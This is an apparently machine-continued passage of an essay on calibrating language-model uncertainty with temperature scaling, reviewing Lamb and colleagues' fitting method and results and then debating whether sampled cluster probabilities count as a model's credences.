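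Suppose a model chooses between two tokens on each of 100 questions, and its leading answer always has a raw probability of 0.80 but is right on only 75 of them. Temperature divides the log-odds, so matching the probability to the accuracy requires $\ln 4 / T = \ln 3$, which gives $T = 1.26$. If the leading answer were right on two thirds of the questions, the fitted temperature would be $\ln 4/\ln 2 = 2$. If it were right on 80 of them, the fitted temperature would be 1.

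Free text has no such formula, because temperature changes the probabilities of tokens, while correctness depends on what the whole answer means. Lamb and colleagues therefore fit the temperature on tokens and use meanings only to choose among the results.

### How the fitting works

They tested the post-trained models Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct (which they call Mistral). The models answered factual questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions from memory. For SQuAD, a reading test, the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Each dataset supplied about 60,000 questions for fitting, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for the final test.

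The first step fits a single temperature without sampling. The model processes a question and the dataset's own answer, and an optimiser adjusts the temperature to lower a loss on the answer's tokens. The loss is either the log-loss or selective smoothing, which applies the log-loss only where the model's top token is correct and rewards a flat distribution where it is wrong. A weight $\alpha$ controls how much the second part counts. Lamb and colleagues tried four values of $\alpha$ as well as the plain log-loss, which gives five candidate temperatures for each model and dataset.

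Unlike log-loss, selective smoothing is not a proper scoring rule. If a model with a large vocabulary could set every probability freely, it would minimize the loss by giving the top token $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ times the true odds of that token being right. For a token that is right 75% of the time, the loss would be lowest at a probability of 0.90 when $\alpha = 0.25$, 0.75 when $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.50 when $\alpha = 0.75$. The choice of loss therefore affects the fitted temperature. *Semantic Calibration of LLMs Through the Lens of Temperature Scaling*, an earlier version of the work, claims only that temperature scaling can improve calibration when paired with an appropriate loss.

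A loss on tokens also depends on how the answer is worded. Suppose the correct answer is always the Beatles, and a model writes "The Beatles" 90% of the time and "Beatles" the rest, while the dataset includes the "The" only 60% of the time. Log-loss would then be lowest at a temperature of $\ln 9/\ln 1.5 = 5.4$, even though the model is never wrong. The prompts reduce this problem by showing the model four or ten example answers from the same dataset.

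In the second step, the model answers each validation question ten times, and a version of DeBERTa groups the answers by meaning, using two-way entailment. A scoring rule then gives each cluster a confidence. Lamb and colleagues keep the candidate temperature with the lowest Brier score. This score is the average squared difference between the confidence in the leading cluster and the outcome, which is 1 if that cluster's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A confidence of 0.7 gives a squared difference of 0.09 when the answer is right and 0.49 when it is wrong. They avoid selecting on calibration alone because that can favour degenerate solutions, such as giving every question the same confidence.

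They mark leniently, counting a question as right if any of up to four answers drawn from the leading cluster matches the reference. This can only raise the measured accuracy, so it makes overconfidence look smaller. They check matches mainly by comparing words, which agreed with an entailment check 91% of the time in a test on TriviaQA. The 9% disagreement is as large as many of the calibration errors they report.

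### Seven ways to score the same ten answers

Because the field has no agreed distribution over meanings, Lamb and colleagues repeat the selection for seven scoring rules. Suppose seven of ten answers name one person and three name another. Each of the seven has a length-normalised likelihood of 0.8, and each of the three has 0.5. The rules give the larger cluster these confidences, after rescaling the two clusters' scores to sum to 1:

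| Rule | Score of a cluster | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Count | number of answers | 0.70 |
| Likelihood | sum of the likelihoods | 0.79 |
| Mean likelihood | average of the likelihoods | 0.62 |
| Internal consistency | sum of the likelihoods times $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is their entropy within the cluster | 0.62 |
| Bayesian | share of answers times the product of the likelihoods | 0.80 |
| Tempered Bayesian | Bayesian score to the power $1/a$, here with $a = 0.5$ | 0.94 |
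| Gibbs | share of answers times the product of the likelihoods to the power $a$, here with $a = 0.5$ | 0.75 |

Only the count estimates the cluster probability. The Bayesian rule can even give the smaller cluster more confidence, because it multiplies more numbers below 1 for the larger one. If all ten likelihoods were 0.5, it would give the cluster of seven a confidence of 0.13. This may be why the top answers under the Bayesian and Gibbs rules were correct less often on Natural Questions.

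### The fitted temperatures

When Lamb and colleagues scored clusters by counting, they arrived at these temperatures:

| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1.26 | 2.00 | 1.38 |
| Qwen | 1.80 | 2.41 | 1.75 |
| Mistral | 1.18 | 1.70 | 1.09 |

Across all seven rules, the values range from 1.00 to 2.41. We would expect values of at least 1 if reward training had made the models overconfident.

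Each model was less accurate on Natural Questions than on TriviaQA and needed a higher temperature. In a separate test with beam search, accuracy was 33% to 43% on Natural Questions and 53% to 72% on TriviaQA. SQuAD doesn't fit this pattern, since Llama got 95.5% of the SQuAD questions right but still needed a higher temperature there than on TriviaQA.

The fitted temperature also depends on the scoring rule, and for Llama on Natural Questions it is 1.47, 1.71 or 2.00. It was higher for the likelihood rule than for the count rule in three of the nine combinations of model and dataset, and the same in the other six. A higher temperature is expected for the likelihood rule because it offsets the double counting caused by likelihood weights.

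The fitted temperature probably also depends on the number of samples. If it is chosen so that the largest cluster's share of ten answers matches accuracy, it also has to offset the small-sample bias in that share, so it may be too high for the exact cluster probabilities. When Lamb and colleagues varied the number of samples from 5 to 25 for Llama on Natural Questions, calibration improved up to about ten samples and little after that.

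### More flexible corrections

One temperature for a whole dataset is a crude correction, so Lamb and colleagues compared it with two more flexible ones. The first, introduced in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, uses a small added network to predict a separate temperature for each token position from the model's internal state. The second is Platt scaling, which in the form used here multiplies each vocabulary token's score by a factor specific to that token and adds a token-specific constant.

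The next table gives the calibration errors using the count as the confidence. These are a variant of the expected calibration error in which every bin holds the same number of answers.

| Model and dataset | One temperature | Per-token temperatures | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.049 | 0.084 | 0.078 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.080 | 0.204 | 0.170 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.064 | 0.152 | 0.109 |
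| Llama, Natural Questions | 0.057 | 0.149 | 0.168 |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 0.155 | 0.315 | 0.314 |
| Mistral, Natural Questions | 0.055 | 0.139 | 0.112 |
| Llama, SQuAD | 0.049 | 0.054 | 0.043 |
| Qwen, SQuAD | 0.058 | 0.056 | 0.050 |
| Mistral, SQuAD | 0.104 | 0.112 | 0.090 |

The single temperature did best in all six comparisons on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, often by a wide margin. On SQuAD, Platt scaling was slightly better for every model.

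Both flexible methods can reproduce a single temperature, so their poor results must come from how they were trained. Lamb and colleagues attribute the results to overfitting. Stop words and punctuation are far more common than the words that carry an answer's meaning, and a network with millions of parameters can lower its loss by adjusting the temperature for those alone. They report that the per-token method often reached a training loss near zero, while the single temperature had a higher training loss but better results on meanings. They also argue that a single temperature never changes the ranking of tokens at a given position, whereas Platt scaling can. A single temperature can still change the ranking of meanings, as in the Paris example.

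Too little training may also have hurt Platt scaling. Lamb and colleagues trained it for two passes through the data, as they did the single temperature, but with a learning rate a tenth as large, so its factors may not have moved far from their starting values.

On SQuAD, the single temperature was the worst of the tested methods under all seven rules for Llama with the count. Its Brier score was 0.067, compared with 0.056 for Platt scaling and 0.058 for per-token temperatures. The models were already well calibrated on SQuAD, but the selection step could choose only among temperatures that the token losses had produced, so it could not leave the temperature at 1.

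Ranking on SQuAD nevertheless improved. For Qwen, semantic entropy based on counts reached an AUROC of 0.780 with the single temperature, 0.665 with Platt scaling and 0.579 with per-token temperatures. When a model is right about 94% of the time, its ten answers usually agree, so many questions have the same entropy. A higher temperature breaks some of these ties, which can help find the rare errors, but it can also make confidence in the many right answers too low.

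### A puzzle in the fixed-temperature results

Lamb and colleagues also report results for two fixed temperatures, 1.0 and 0.5, but these are hard to reconcile with the fitted values. For Qwen on Natural Questions, the fitted temperature is 2.41, which implies that the model is overconfident at 1.0. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 should normally make it more overconfident and increase the calibration error, but the reported error falls from 0.487 in the row labelled 1.0 to 0.319 in the row labelled 0.5.

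Two details suggest that the row labelled 0.5 may belong to a temperature near 1. For Mistral on TriviaQA, five of the seven rules have a fitted temperature of 1.00, and four of those five have calibration errors within 0.001 of the error in the row labelled 0.5. Platt scaling, which may have stayed close to the raw distribution, has errors within 0.01 of that row's for Llama and Qwen on all three datasets when scored by counting.

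Nothing confirms this explanation. The project's web page, *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Models via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025), has the same labels. The abstract of a workshop version, *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025), doesn't address the pattern. The comparison between 0.5 and 1.0 therefore doesn't support either temperature.

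### Two meanings of "base"

Lamb and colleagues use "base model" to mean a chat model whose temperature hasn't been corrected, and they conclude that such models are poorly calibrated over meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues instead use the term for a model that has only been pretrained, and they call such models remarkably well calibrated. They call the post-trained versions "instruct" models.

The findings agree once the terms are sorted out. Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruct models are often overconfident at $T = 1$, and fitted temperatures above 1 indicate the same thing. The puzzle about the labels doesn't change this, because Qwen's error on Natural Questions is at least 0.319 whichever row is the true $T = 1$. The measure of confidence doesn't explain the apparent conflict either, because Nakkiran and colleagues note that their measure is the same as the count-based one when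 applied to the full distribution.

Together, the two papers also imply that a temperature fitted by log-loss to the pretrained-only versions of these models, with short answers and similar prompts, should be close to 1. Lamb and colleagues' 2026 experiments cover only post-trained models, so they don't test this prediction.

### Reliability or belief?

A fitted temperature was a good guide to how far users should trust an answer on the two datasets where the models answered from memory. It may not reveal a credence, though, because the fitting uses the correct answers, which the model doesn't have.

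The model discussed earlier gives its leading answer a probability of 0.80 on 100 questions and is right on 75, so its fitted temperature is 1.26. If corrections to the answer key show that about eight of those 75 answers were wrong, the fitted temperature rises to 2. The network, the questions and the assigned probabilities are the same, so it is hard to see how the model's credences could have changed. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that calibration is a property of a model together with a distribution of questions and correct answers. A temperature chosen to achieve calibration also depends on both.

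A similar difficulty arises because the fitted temperature depends on the dataset. If Llama gives one of two single-token answers a raw probability of 0.80, its fitted confidence in that answer is 0.75 at the TriviaQA temperature and 0.67 at the Natural Questions temperature. Both datasets consist of factual questions, and some questions could belong to either. Someone would have to decide which dataset a question came from before stating the model's credence about it.

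If we define a model's credences as its fitted probabilities, we also can no longer say that reward training made the model overconfident. People are overconfident when they believe things more strongly than their record justifies. If a friend is 90% sure of things that turn out true 60% of the time, a sensible listener gives the friend's next such claim a credence of about 0.6, but the friend still believes it at 0.9. If we defined the friend's credence as the corrected number, the friend could not be overconfident on average, however poor the record.

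Lamb and colleagues instead compare fitting a temperature to training a small set of added weights with LoRA. They write that the fitting "adjusts the model's beliefs to align with the uncertainty of the new domain". On this view, it is ordinary fine-tuning with a single parameter. They also cite earlier evidence that pretrained models need recalibration for each new domain.

This reply is better than it may first appear, because pretraining also adjusts a model to text that contains correct answers. Fitting the temperature with log-loss continues that process on a narrower dataset. Anyone who accepts a pretrained model's probabilities as credences therefore can't reject the fitted ones merely because training data shaped them. It also doesn't matter that the temperature sits outside the network. If the fitted temperature is $T = 2$, for example, dividing the weights and constants of the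 network's last layer by 2 produces a network whose raw distribution is the fitted one.

But adjusting a belief produces a new one. If we build Llama's two temperatures into its last layer, we get one network for TriviaQA and another for Natural Questions, each with its own probabilities. The argument from fine-tuning might show that the fitted probabilities are these two networks' credences, but it gives no reason to attribute them to the original Llama, whose credences the fitting was supposed to reveal. The correction also contains very little information. It reflects how overconfident the model was across a whole collection of questions, and it lowers confidence by the same rule on a question the model answers reliably and on one where it is guessing.

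Improving reliability doesn't require changing the sampler. One could draw answers at $T = 1$, record how often the leading cluster is right at each share, and report that frequency in place of the share. Gruber, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *Eigenvalue Calibration for Semantic Embeddings of Large Language Models*, also apply their correction after sampling the answers. They represent each answer as a vector that encodes its meaning and combine the vectors into a matrix. The matrix's eigenvalues sum to 1 and show how widely the meanings spread. The researchers apply the temperature to these eigenvalues instead of to tokens.

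Corrections of this kind avoid the nonsense that a temperature of 2.41 would probably produce in longer answers. They also make it clear that the share comes from the model and the correction comes from marking its answers. A table that converts a share of 0.8 into a confidence of 0.67 is a record of past performance, and few people would describe it as the model's state of belief. A fitted temperature draws on the same kind of record, but it is easier to mistake for a measurement of the model because it changes the sampled answers themselves.

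## Does the number belong to the model or to the sampler?

Fitting a temperature makes cluster probabilities more reliable, but it requires correct answers that the model doesn't have, so it leaves open whether any of these probabilities is the model's own degree of belief. Keeling and Street (2024) examine this question in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. They ask what researchers mean when they call a model 70% confident, and whether the usual methods could detect such a state if it existed.

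### What researchers attribute to a model

Keeling and Street treat a credence as a mental state that helps to cause behaviour. Many economists use the word in a weaker sense, to mean a number calculated from an agent's choices, whatever goes on inside the agent. Keeling and Street argue that researchers on language models need the stronger sense. These researchers present confidence as an insight into how a model processes a question, and a number derived from the model's choices would not explain that process.

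Researchers' talk of confidence doesn't seem to be shorthand for next-token probabilities, because they also attribute to models confidence in claims about the world, such as who directed the film *Fight Club*. Nor does it seem to be shorthand for any number that happens to be calibrated. Keeling and Street argue that many of these researchers want models to be honest about their own internal states and warn that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. That warning makes sense only if the researchers think the model has a confidence of its own to report.

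It is unclear whether a language model has credences, or degrees of belief. Credences might be the best explanation of some abilities, such as navigating a space described to the model only in text, but statistical patterns in language might also explain them. Researchers have also trained small networks, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activations whether a statement is true, and the probes do better than chance. Keeling and Street point out that the probes would also succeed if the model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with truth. They consider credences in language models plausible but the evidence inconclusive.

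Others are more confident. Betz and Richardson, in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, trained models on synthetic text and argue that suitably trained models hold coherent degrees of belief and revise them in response to new evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein defend attributing beliefs to models against several sceptical challenges, though they consider the data on models' dispositions to act inconclusive.

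### What repeated answers are supposed to show

Researchers can estimate a model's confidence by asking it to state a number, reading the probability it assigns to a token such as "True", or asking the same question many times and counting the answers. In Keeling and Street's example, a model that names David Fincher as the director in 95 of 100 trials would be about 95% confident in that answer.

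Keeling and Street see temperature as a problem for counting. They reason that if a model has credences, these are presumably encoded in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. But the user chooses the temperature, so the shares of sampled answers depend on something outside the model. Top-p raises the same problem, since a value close to 0 makes almost any model look certain. They suggest sampling at the temperature used in training, typically 1, with a top-p of 1, which excludes no tokens.

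They recommend this raw distribution only to avoid distortion, and still see no positive reason to think that the shares follow the model's credences. A comparison with people shows why such a reason is needed. Someone who is 70% sure that Fincher directed the film, and has to name a director, will say "Fincher" every time. A share of 0.7 indicates a credence of 0.7 only if the speaker picks answers at random in proportion to credence. Good calibration at $T = 1$ shows that the shares track accuracy, but they could do that without reflecting the model's beliefs.

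Asking the model to state its confidence as a number doesn't avoid the sampler, because the sampler draws that number at random too. Keeling and Street allow that a hundred replies clustered around 95% might be evidence of high confidence, but a single reply can't be.

### From tokens to propositions

Reading token probabilities directly avoids sampling noise, but it requires a rule for turning them into credences in propositions. Suppose we ask a model whether Fincher directed the film, and it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5, "Sure" 0.1, "No" 0.2 and irrelevant replies 0.2. Counting only "Yes" gives a credence of 0.5. Adding "Sure" gives 0.6, the probability of the affirmative cluster, but the credence in the denial would then be 0.2, and the two don't sum to 1. Dividing the affirmative probability by the total for affirmative and negative replies gives 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

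Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, define a model's credence in a proposition $p$ by this last calculation:

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Here $as(p)$ is the total probability of all replies that assent to $p$, and $ds(p)$ is the total for replies that dissent.

Keeling and Street consider essentially the same rule and reject it for two reasons. Replies such as "probably" and "unsure" also express an attitude to the claim, and there is no obvious way to combine a probability of 0.70 for "Yes" with one of 0.12 for "probably". Rewording the question also changes the probabilities. Hofweber and colleagues leave out hedged replies on purpose because they want to test whether a model's hedges match its credence, which they could hardly do if the hedges helped determine that credence.

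Their definition doesn't specify a temperature. In the example, the credence of 0.75 rises to 0.87 at $T = 0.5$ and falls to 0.70 at $T = 2$. So even a correct rule for getting from tokens to propositions would give a different credence at each temperature.

### Why the probability axioms cannot choose

Rational credences should obey the axioms of probability, so one might hope that the axioms rule out the wrong settings. Hofweber and colleagues cite a theorem that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998, which shows that for any credences that break the axioms, there are others that obey them and are closer to the truth in every possible case. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.8 in a claim and 0.4 in its denial. If the claim is true, the squared errors add up to 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20, and if it is false, they add up to 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 obey the axioms and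 have lower total errors in both cases, 0.18 and 0.98.

The sampler rescales the probabilities at every step, so the cluster probabilities for a single question satisfy the probability axioms at every temperature and with every cut-off: they are non-negative and sum to 1. An answer might have a probability of 0.80 at $T = 1$ and 0.94 at $T = 0.5$. If the answer is right, 0.94 is closer to the truth, and if it is wrong, 0.80 is closer, so neither number is better in both cases.

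We can't use expected scores to choose between the probabilities at $T = 1$ and $T = 0.5$. Under any strictly proper rule, including squared error and log-loss, the expected score is best when we report the same probability we used to calculate the expectation. If we calculate with the probability at $T = 1$, the expected squared error is 0.16 for reporting 0.80 and 0.18 for reporting 0.94. If we calculate with the probability at $T = 0.5$, the expected errors are 0.075 and 0.055. We could only choose between the two by scoring them against the real answers, which means fitting a temperature.

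The axioms are more restrictive when applied across several questions. Suppose we know that the director was David Fincher, Sofia Coppola or Quentin Tarantino, and we ask about each separately. If "Yes" has probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the sum is 1.1, when it should be 1. If each reply is a choice between two tokens, lowering the temperature to about 0.72 brings the sum to 1. But if the first probability were 0.7, the sum would exceed 1 at every positive temperature, because the first two probabilities would always add up to 1 and the third would always be above zero. Coherence therefore doesn't identify a privileged temperature, since it selects about 0.72 for one set of questions and none for the other.

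*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats coherence as one of four criteria for belief, alongside accuracy, uniformity and use. Particular settings might suit the other three criteria better, but probably not the same setting for all three. A fitted temperature is better for accuracy, while the deployed system's setting could be better for use.

### Is the credence in the weights?

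There are four positions. On the readout view, the credence is in the weights, and the sampler is a measuring device whose effects we can correct for. On the system view, the credence belongs to the whole deployed system, including the sampler. On the stability view, only what stays the same when the settings change counts as credence. On the frequency view, there is no credence, only a frequency of outputs.

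Keeling and Street assume the readout view when they place a model's credences, if it has any, in its weights. The best argument for this view is that the network computes its scores before the sampler acts. For the same question, the network gives the first token the same scores at every temperature, and importance weights can recover the raw cluster probabilities from samples drawn at another temperature.

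However, the correction works equally well in the other direction, so being able to undo a setting's effect doesn't show which setting was undistorted. If the leading answer has a probability of 0.80 at $T = 1$ and 0.94 at $T = 0.5$, weighting it by 0.85 and its rival by 3.4 makes samples drawn at $T = 0.5$ match the distribution at $T = 1$. Weights of 1.18 and 0.29 do the reverse.

Changing the sampling temperature can change a credence enough to justify a different action. This makes it unlike a change of units, since 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit describe the same weather. Suppose a ticket costs 0.90 and pays 1 if the answer is right. An agent who cares only about the average payoff should buy it with a credence of 0.94 and refuse it with a credence of 0.80.

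The readout view therefore has to rely on training to single out $T = 1$, and it is too simple to say that the credences are "in the weights". Sampling a network at $T = 2$ gives every string the same probability as sampling at $T = 1$ from a copy with the last layer's weights and constants halved. If the raw distribution contains the credences, the original might have a credence of 0.80 where the copy has 0.67, even though the two behave identically at these settings. A defender can reasonably answer that training scored the original at $T = 1$ and never scored the copy, but this makes a credence depend on a model's history as well as its weights.

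Training history also matters to Hofweber and colleagues, and their view complicates the case for $T = 1$. They argue that a belief is a state that is defective if false. Pretraining on ordinary text corrects a model only for predicting the text badly, so they conclude that it doesn't produce beliefs. Later training can produce them if it rewards truthfulness, but the log-loss argument for $T = 1$ holds only until reward training begins. So on their account, the models for which $T = 1$ is best justified generally have no beliefs, and reward training can give a model beliefs while moving it away from the distribution that log-loss favoured.

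### The whole distribution and its likeliest string

Machine translation research gives the readout view some empirical support. Critics had often judged translation models by the mode, the single most probable string, which for many inputs was an empty translation. Eikema and Aziz (2020) argue in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* that the mode, which MAP (maximum a posteriori) decoding chooses, is a poor summary of what a model has learned. They trained models to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, and drew 1,000 translations of each sentence from the raw distribution.

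Translation systems normally use beam search, which looks for the mode. On sentences held out from the training data, the beam search output appeared among the 1,000 samples for 54% to 92% of inputs, depending on the languages and direction. On Nepali and Sinhala test sentences from other sources, it appeared for only 5% to 8%. Empty translations were also rare, appearing about once in 1,000 samples for the inputs that produced any. The samples were reasonably close to human translations in length and word choice, while beam search usually produced shorter text. Eikema and Aziz conclude that patterns across many samples better represent "the model and its beliefs".

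They don't recommend using a random sample as the final translation. On the test sentences, single samples averaged 22.4 on METEOR, which measures similarity to a human translation, compared with 28.6 for beam search. Choosing the sample most similar on average to a set of 30 samples raised the score to 28.8. In this approach, the distribution represents what the model has learned, and a separate decision rule selects the output.

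We can apply the same rule to meaning clusters. If we count two strings as similar exactly when they mean the same thing, the rule selects a string from the largest cluster, even if the most probable string means something else.

These results are good evidence against using greedy decoding to study what a model has learned. They are much weaker evidence about temperatures near 1, because Eikema and Aziz compared raw samples with a search for the mode, not with samples at a temperature of 0.9. Later work partly defends the mode. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees that a model has to be judged as a whole distribution but still looks for uses of the mode. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) found that modes were often of high quality when they weren't empty. For the language model LLaMA, most prompts with a non-empty mode asked for a fact with a single answer. The mode may therefore be a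 sensible answer to short factual questions, but knowing that an answer is the mode doesn't show how much probability the model assigns to it.

### A belief behind noisy choices

The readout view can distinguish a credence from a share of answers. Models of human choice often assume that a person has a hidden belief and acts on it with some randomness. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) applies this idea to language models.

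They gave nine models up to 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, sixteen prompts asked for probability judgements or decisions, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet. Their statistical model assumes a single hidden belief $z$ per case, between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no decision, it sets

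$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = \alpha + \beta \ln\frac{z}{1 - z}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants for each prompt. Together they determine the threshold, which is the belief at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and a larger $\beta$ makes the switch between them sharper.

For the most capable models, a belief inferred from some of the answers predicted the others well, ranking about 80% to 95% of pairs correctly. These models also came closer to acting on a sharp threshold, so they nearly always said "yes" on one side of it and "no" on the other. Their share of "yes" answers is therefore a poor measure of how far the belief is from the threshold.

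The formula also shows how temperature could change the share without changing the belief. For a one-token decision, temperature divides the log-odds, and therefore both $\alpha$ and $\beta$, by $T$, so the threshold stays the same. With $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 5$, a belief of 0.6 leads to "yes" 88% of the time at $T = 1$, 98% at $T = 0.5$ and 73% at $T = 2$.

This is probably the most promising form of the readout view, but Smolin and Wilder sampled only at $T = 1$, so they did not test whether the inferred belief stays the same at other temperatures. The scale of $z$ also comes from the models' stated probabilities, which are themselves sampled. Stated probabilities may be less sensitive to temperature than shares of answers, as they were for the forecaster that Sarfati and colleagues tested. But if they are the better measure of belief, we have no reason to treat cluster probabilities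 as the credence at any temperature.

### Does it belong to the deployed system?

The best argument for the system view is that a system that recommends medical tests or places bets acts through its sampler. Smolin and Wilder cite interpretationism, the philosophical view that a system has beliefs and desires if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. If a system's actions determine what it believes, then everything that shapes those actions should count, including the sampler. Aboulalaâ (2026) adds in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that where users can no longer change the settings, the sampler becomes part of the model, and developers tune it together with post-training.

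The share of answers still wouldn't necessarily be the system's credence. If a system names Fincher in 99 of 100 trials, we can't infer a credence of 0.99, because an agent with a credence of 0.6 would name Fincher every time. Offering the system bets at different odds would be a better test.

The main objection is that a user who can still change the temperature would be able to change what the system believes without giving it any evidence. Lowering $T$ from 1 to 0.5 turns odds of 4 to 1 into 16 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, that change would require evidence four times as likely if the leading answer is right as if it is wrong. If the odds start at 1.5 to 1, the same change in temperature is equivalent to evidence with a ratio of only 1.5. The ratio always equals the original odds, so halving the temperature from 1 has the same effect as counting the system's existing opinion again as independent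 evidence.

A defender of the system view can reply that beliefs sometimes change for bad reasons. Hofweber and colleagues accept that developers can change a model's beliefs by fine-tuning or editing it, which they describe as an external modification rather than a rational process for the model itself. Changing the temperature could be another such modification. This reply makes the system view consistent, but it implies that two requests sent a second apart can switch a system's beliefs on nearly every subject and then switch them back. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tests models against Bayesian norms, which assumes that belief should respond to evidence. If that is right, a quantity that changes so easily without new evidence is a poor candidate for belief.

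The sampler can also change beliefs in a less objectionable way, by determining what the model writes while it reasons. Smolin and Wilder had two models produce several separate lines of reasoning about each of 30 cases per area, and asked for a probability several times after each line. Typically, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a case came from which line of reasoning the sampler had produced. A belief that follows from an argument the model has just written is easier to accept than one that follows from a sampler setting, even if the argument was selected by chance. Smolin and Wilder conclude that it is sometimes useful to distinguish the beliefs of an instance (the model together with the text so far) from those of the underlying model.

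Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, likewise attributes "quasi-beliefs" to virtual entities tied to conversation threads rather than to abstract models. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that the characters models simulate could plausibly have minds. They are responding to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who objects that several models may help simulate one character. But placing beliefs in a thread or a character doesn't by itself make the temperature part of the believer. The thread would include the conversation's text, and the temperature might matter only through its effect on that text.

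### Does only what is stable count?

Measurements of human beliefs also depend on the method, as a speaker in the blog dialogue *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (Jessica, 2026) points out when an audience member objects to the word "beliefs" for language models. When methods disagree, a common response is to look for what they have in common, and the stability view applies this approach to decoding settings. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, and the leading one has a raw probability of 0.80. Temperatures from 0.5 to 2 give that token probabilities from 0.94 down to 0.67, and the model's credence would be that whole range. If we allowed every temperature, the range would extend from 0.5 to 1, and we would know only which token is more probable.

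With longer answers, even the order can change. In the interjection example, Paris is more likely than Berlin at $T = 1$ but less likely at $T = 0.5$, while Bonn is less likely than both at every positive temperature. The only order that holds at all these temperatures is therefore partial, with Bonn last and no fact about whether the model favours Paris or Berlin. That might be the right description of a model whose answer depends on a meaningless interjection, but it doesn't settle the comparison a user would care about.

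Anyone who holds the stability view must also specify which settings count. Greedy decoding gives one answer a probability of 1, and a severe cut-off can give a real option a probability of 0. Someone who excludes these settings as distortions must already have an idea of the undistorted distribution. A narrow range around $T = 1$ avoids the extremes, but centring it on 1 needs the same defence as in the readout view.

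Stability across prompts is more informative about a model than stability across temperatures. Smolin and Wilder presented the same decision as a bet, as a pair of costs for the two kinds of error, and as a probability threshold. Weaker models often applied different thresholds to these equivalent versions, while the strongest models largely avoided this. Their consistency is evidence about the models because a model can respond differently to two wordings of the same decision. The softmax formula guarantees that the more probable of two tokens stays more probable at every temperature, so observing this adds no information.

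### Is there only a frequency?

On the frequency view, no setting has to be treated as the correct one. If an answer has a probability of 0.80 at $T = 1$ and 0.94 at $T = 0.5$, both numbers correctly describe how often the procedure produces that answer at each setting. They don't conflict, just as two differently weighted dice can land on six at different rates. Aboulalaâ takes this position on single tokens, writing that a next-token probability of 0.7 is "an estimated token frequency, not a degree of belief in a proposition".

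Grouping answers by meaning overcomes part of this objection, because a cluster, unlike a token, corresponds to a proposition. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have such intentions. If they are right, the strings in a cluster mean the same thing to us, but the cluster's probability could hardly measure the model's commitment to that meaning. Their argument depends on a contested view of meaning and mind, and Keeling, Grzankowski and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, criticise attempts to debunk AI mentality more generally.

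A more practical objection is that frequencies alone don't explain why a model behaves consistently across different prompts. If a model had only separate output frequencies for each prompt, we would have no reason to expect its stated probability that a patient is ill to predict whether it accepts a bet on the diagnosis. In Smolin and Wilder's tests, a single inferred belief predicted such decisions for the most capable models, even in an area and a type of prompt that they had left out when fitting their statistical model.

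Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that they are evidence of belief. Their results also support a hidden quantity inferred from many different answers, rather than the share of samples in a meaning cluster. So one can accept that capable models have something like beliefs and still hold that a cluster probability is only a frequency that the model and the sampler produce together.
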